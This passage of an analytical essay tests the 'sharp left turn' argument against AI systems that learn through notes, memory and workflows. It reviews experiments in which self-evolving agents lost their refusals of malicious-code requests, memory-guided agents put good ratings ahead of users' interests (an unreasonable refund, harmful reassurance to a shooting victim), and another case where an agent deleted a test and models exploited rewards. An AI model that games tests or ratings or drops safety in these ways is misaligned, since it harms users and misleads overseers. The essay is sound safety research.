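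Genes have also changed little in response to culture, compared with how much culture has changed. Lactase persistence is a real adaptation, but Byrnes notes in a reply to a comment under *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people made stone tools 100,000 years ago and make nuclear weapons now with basically the same brains.

So the argument works for humans, with some allowance for the influence of reproduction on culture, but it doesn't settle whether evolution "failed". Byrnes describes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct and that most still want children. He answers that his imaginary designer, Ev, could have had any of several goals, so nobody can say whether she would be pleased. She would certainly be surprised, which is all that follows from the four premises.

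### Pope's conditions for a repeat

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that an AI developer could get a jump like the human one, for the same mechanical reasons, only by doing three things:

- deliberately creating an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
- giving that learner roughly a billion times more optimisation (adjustment towards a better score) than the outer process gets;
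- letting it run with no supervision, limits or intervention.

In humans, the inner learner is the brain, whose objective is built from things like hunger and pain and doesn't include genes. Pope compares meeting these conditions to using landmines as hubcaps, because the design would be terrible even for someone who cared only about capabilities. He mentions a training method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

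He also argues that AI has little wasted learning for a new technique to recover. Developers train most new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more compute than the last. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would add about 11%, a far smaller effect than culture had.

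This calculation covers training but not use. Kulveit thinks current AI learning is obviously inefficient. As a test, he suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the model has retained it. A model that millions of people use loses nearly everything it works out in their sessions, much as what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

Counted by requests, the discarded work could even meet Pope's billion-to-one condition. Cursor's autocomplete model handled 400 million requests a day, and a service of that size would handle about 22 billion in eight weeks on the same weights. But the ratio of requests to releases, like the count of brain updates, is a poor measure of how much useful learning is available to keep, because most requests contain nothing new to learn and each release takes a great many training steps.

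Pope thought fast progress was possible if AIs contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. He considered the second riskier, arguing that a model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture, and that a loop in which models learn from the outputs of models could shift their values away from ones people can live with. He still expected the risk to be manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

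Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a small version of that riskier route. In one method, a single model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe, even on requests unrelated to code, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps they tracked. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

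The models were mostly small, and a large developer would put far more work into safety training. But the result fits poorly with Pope's expectation, because practice at writing code affected how the models behaved in quite different situations.

### How much one case can show

Mowshowitz thinks Pope's conditions are too strict. He says the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone created the inner process deliberately, that the process doesn't need a billionfold advantage if it is better at the relevant work, and that supervision can be present but inadequate. He sees AIs that contribute to AI research as closely analogous to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather their own data as resembling people preparing lessons for their children. He argues that these are the same mechanisms Pope credits for the human jump.

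Pope replied in the comments that his conditions applied only to a repeat by the same mechanism, and that he hadn't claimed they covered every way AI could go wrong. He rated the resemblance as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He also rejected resemblance as a measure of risk, arguing that the right method is to model the causes in each case and carry over only what the cases share. This method gives him undisputed lessons such as "more optimisation power leads to faster progress".

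Bayes' rule makes the disagreement about evidence more precise. Let F be the hypothesis that fast learners inside slow processes generally tend to break away suddenly, and let J be the human jump. Then:

odds of F after seeing J = odds of F before × P(J given F) / P(J given not-F)

Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people had consciously pursued reproduction, everyone would have found that reassuring, so what happened instead must count as a warning. Pope replies that such a world is nearly impossible. He thinks the jump was almost certain whether or not F is true, because culture removed a bottleneck that only evolution had. If so, the fraction is about 1, and the human example should not change our estimate of whether F is true.

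Kulveit's doubts about the history would put the fraction above 1. Suppose Pope's explanation has a 50% chance of being right, in which case the jump was certain, and that if he is wrong, the jump had only a 10% chance of happening without F. Then P(J given not-F) is 0.55, and someone who initially gave F a 20% chance should raise that to about 31%. If they had only 10% confidence in Pope's explanation, they should raise it to about 57%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that Pope's claim of "no evidence" requires near certainty about events that left few traces.

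Kulveit is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction. Checking the four premises on actual AI systems avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't require knowing why human capabilities grew so quickly.

### Long reasoning and lasting notes

After developers began training models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, a reader asked Pope whether this had changed his mind. A long chain of reasoning is a search inside the model, and if training rewards only the final answer, the arrangement somewhat resembles evolution acting on a brain. The reader thought it came close to meeting all three of Pope's conditions.

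Another commenter noted that the model doesn't begin each problem as a blank slate, since it already has a representation of human values from earlier training. The commenter expected that training, which can now act on the content of the model's reasoning, would lose that ability because developers might move to forms of reasoning more efficient than human language.

Like other in-context learning, though, long reasoning resembles culture only if the harness saves its conclusions for later sessions. So although reinforcement learning again suggests a fast process inside a slow one, a file of saved lessons does more to support the comparison with culture.

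Byrnes thinks open-ended progress requires new ideas, selection of the ones that work, and accumulation of later ideas on top of them, so saving conclusions isn't enough either. He criticises Pope for focusing on how much information humans pass on and neglecting how they choose what to keep. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which of their ideas are coherent. In January 2025 Byrnes thought AI models supplied ideas while people still had to do most of the selecting and accumulating.

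The experiments on playbooks and skills support his emphasis on selection, because notes that models wrote for themselves helped much more reliably when something checked the notes. A coding agent with good tests can therefore accumulate useful methods without much help, but an agent that drafts legal advice probably needs someone to tell it which of its lessons are right.

### What developers can do that genes cannot

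Nothing that happens in a session changes the weights, so training can't correct a model between releases, just as genes can't correct an organism during its life. But the people who run the training, if they also run the model, can act in other ways, for example by changing an instruction or removing a tool the same day. Natural selection has no counterpart to these people. This is one reason the analogy fails when people try to rescue it by equating programmers with evolution, as Pope says they often do.

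Developers can also look ahead by giving a model practice with a kind of tool before customers have it, or by testing how it behaves when one agent's notes reach another. Byrnes supports such testing but doubts that it can give high confidence about an AI that keeps learning, because a test can't include ideas the AI hasn't had yet. He thinks supervision during use is the more important difference from the human case, since Ev was away for 100,000 years.

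Developers can also learn more from each case than natural selection can. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* counts missing information, as well as missing time, as part of slack. A whole life of learning affects natural selection only through one noisy result, the number of descendants. A developer with access to a session can see that the model deleted a test, what error came before the deletion and what the user said afterwards. The correction can then target the actual fault, even if it takes four months to reach the weights. This advantage shrinks when a contract keeps sessions out of training, or when the change lies in how a company's staff divide their work.

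Supervisors also have to detect the problem. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases while its weights stayed fixed. Its safety, which they checked every ten rounds, was stable until it collapsed at round 60. They found in the logs that the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is clear enough. A developer who watched only customer ratings might have thought the agent was improving.

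People still choose many of the prompts and workflows that make a deployed system more capable. An engineer writes the instruction file, for example, and a manager decides who approves code. The system therefore changes mostly in the direction its customers want, rather than towards goals of its own. This removes much of the worry behind the sharp left turn, though some customers want things that the developer or the public would object to.

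Human choice gives less protection when a harmful workflow looks harmless. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a program spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary coding problems. The winning version generated three answers independently and picked the best. Few engineers would object to that design, but the system went from refusing 36.3% of requests for malicious code to refusing 5.6%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

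The selection step explains at least part of the change. It favoured detailed, complete answers, and the most complete answer to a malicious request is often the most dangerous. In one case it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation. An instruction to consider safety when choosing raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

### Notes that outlive the model

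A new model inherits its customer's files much as a child is born into a culture. The instruction file, the lessons and the workflow stay in place when the weights change, and the experiments with skills from Opus 5.5 showed that one model's know-how can help another. A developer can test new weights with its own prompts and tools but not with every customer's private notes, so each upgrade creates combinations of weights and notes that nobody has tried.

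Notes can change what a model refuses to do as well as how competent it is. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open coding model, three rounds of practice on real software faults and had the agent distil strategies from its work. Adding these strategies to the model's context cut its refusals of requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the model often failed to produce working malicious code when it didn't refuse. Part of the fall in refusals may be due to the longer prompt. Telling the model to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

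Pope had proposed a similar test, which was to pick an alignment technique and a capability technique at random and check whether the second weakened the first. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expected no catastrophic interference between any pair. Most of his advances were changes to architecture or training. The memory and workflow experiments tested techniques that work without changing the weights, and the effects were large.

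A harmful memory can also mislead a model that didn't write it. The researchers composed 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had received. They gave the same histories to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one medical case, the agent's history favoured reassurance, and Gemini comforted a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models put good ratings ahead of the user's interests in 71.8% of cases. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%.

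The researchers designed the cases to bring out this fault, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in practice. The models also date from 2025. The experiment does show that replacing the model wouldn't necessarily remove a problem in its notes.

Inherited tools carry a similar risk. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where the ages and postcodes left behind could have identified patients. A check when the agent first wrote the tool would have missed the problem, because the tool was adequate for its original job. Shao and colleagues recommend a second check whenever an agent reuses a tool in a new setting, but they didn't test how well this works.

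Customers can test whether an AI system's notes are causing a fault by temporarily removing them, which a society can't do with its culture. When the researchers removed the memories from their 40 cases, none of the models behaved unsafely. A company that removes its notes can then restore only the ones it trusts, though it would lose some useful lessons for a while.

### Whether absorbing a technique shapes its aims

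Developers can train a model on methods that users invented. Genetic inheritance can't pass on inventions this way. Lactase persistence helps adults digest milk, but no gene encodes how to make cheese, so each generation has to learn it again. A coding model trained on many users' ways of working can use those methods from its first session with a new customer.

This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. Once training has absorbed a technique, it has been through the slower process, so that premise of the argument no longer holds for it. Cursor can complete the cycle in hours for anything its reward signals capture.

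But training can make a technique work better without affecting what the model uses it for. Suppose customers discover that an assistant solves more problems if it makes several attempts and keeps the one that passes the tests. If the developer builds this into training and rewards solved problems, the next model will be better at making and comparing attempts. Training with that reward won't teach it to mention an attempt that damaged a file, or to refuse to work out how to break into someone's computer.

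By this reference's definition, the gain from that technique is no longer unshaped, because a training update has responded to it. That definition is too loose for safety purposes. A stricter one would count a technique as shaped only after the developer had also tested or trained the model on cases where it shouldn't use the technique. Jackson and colleagues found reward exploits in Composer even though its training was only hours behind its use, which shows how much the two definitions can differ.

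Genes for digesting milk made dairying more rewarding but did not direct what people did with their herds. Training that only makes users' inventions more effective works similarly, so absorbing those inventions can resemble the genetic response to culture more than its speed suggests.

There is a reasonable case that this doesn't matter much. Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge, as Byrnes summarises their view, think alignment may extend further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, is firmly against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. A model with a robust aversion to causing harm could apply it to techniques that didn't exist when it was trained, so developers wouldn't have to teach it the proper use of each one.

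Byrnes doubts that such motives will stay intact as an AI keeps acquiring new ideas and options, and he says the question can't be settled with today's models. Shao and colleagues' coding agent gives a more modest reason for concern. Its refusals seemed almost perfectly reliable until its context included notes about fixing software. Refusing is a narrow habit, and a model's broader aims may well be more stable, but they are much harder to measure.

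*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment carries over to a new situation. Researchers could run a similar experiment on deployed systems by training two copies of a model on the same user-invented technique, rewarding one copy only for results and the other for both results and appropriate use. If both copies behaved equally well with the next new technique, absorbing skills quickly would be less of a concern.

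### Where all four premises hold

Applied to AI, the four premises don't stand or fall together, and the answers vary with how people deploy the model.

| Deployment | Does the system improve faster than its weights change? | Do the improvements persist outside training? | Is the developer unable to intervene? | Are training's responses comparatively small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without memory | Only within a session | No, unless the user keeps a copy | No | No |
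| Hosted coding assistant with notes and tests | Yes for notes and tools, often not for whole organisations | Yes | No, if someone notices the fault | Usually not |
| Assistant retrained every few hours | Barely | Partly, since customers keep their files | No | Not for what the reward measures |
| Downloaded model with its own memory and no updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because there are none |

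The answers about how training responds are the least certain. For a hosted assistant, they rest on evidence that new models explain most of the growth in programmers' output, and on a calculated unshaped gain of between 1.3 and 2, which assumes that feedback takes 12 weeks to reach the weights. The answers could change if the feedback is a year old or if gains compound.

Only the downloaded model satisfies every premise. Even in that case, the conclusion could be unimpressive. Without reliable feedback, the system may fill its memory with bad lessons, and if gains on fixed weights level off, its drift will be limited. Its owner may also install new weights.

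A hosted service would move closer to that case if its agents wrote and selected most of their own notes, passed them between customers, and worked for long periods without anyone reading the results. A pause in training would move it even closer. The developer could still intervene, but it would be less and less able to tell when it should.
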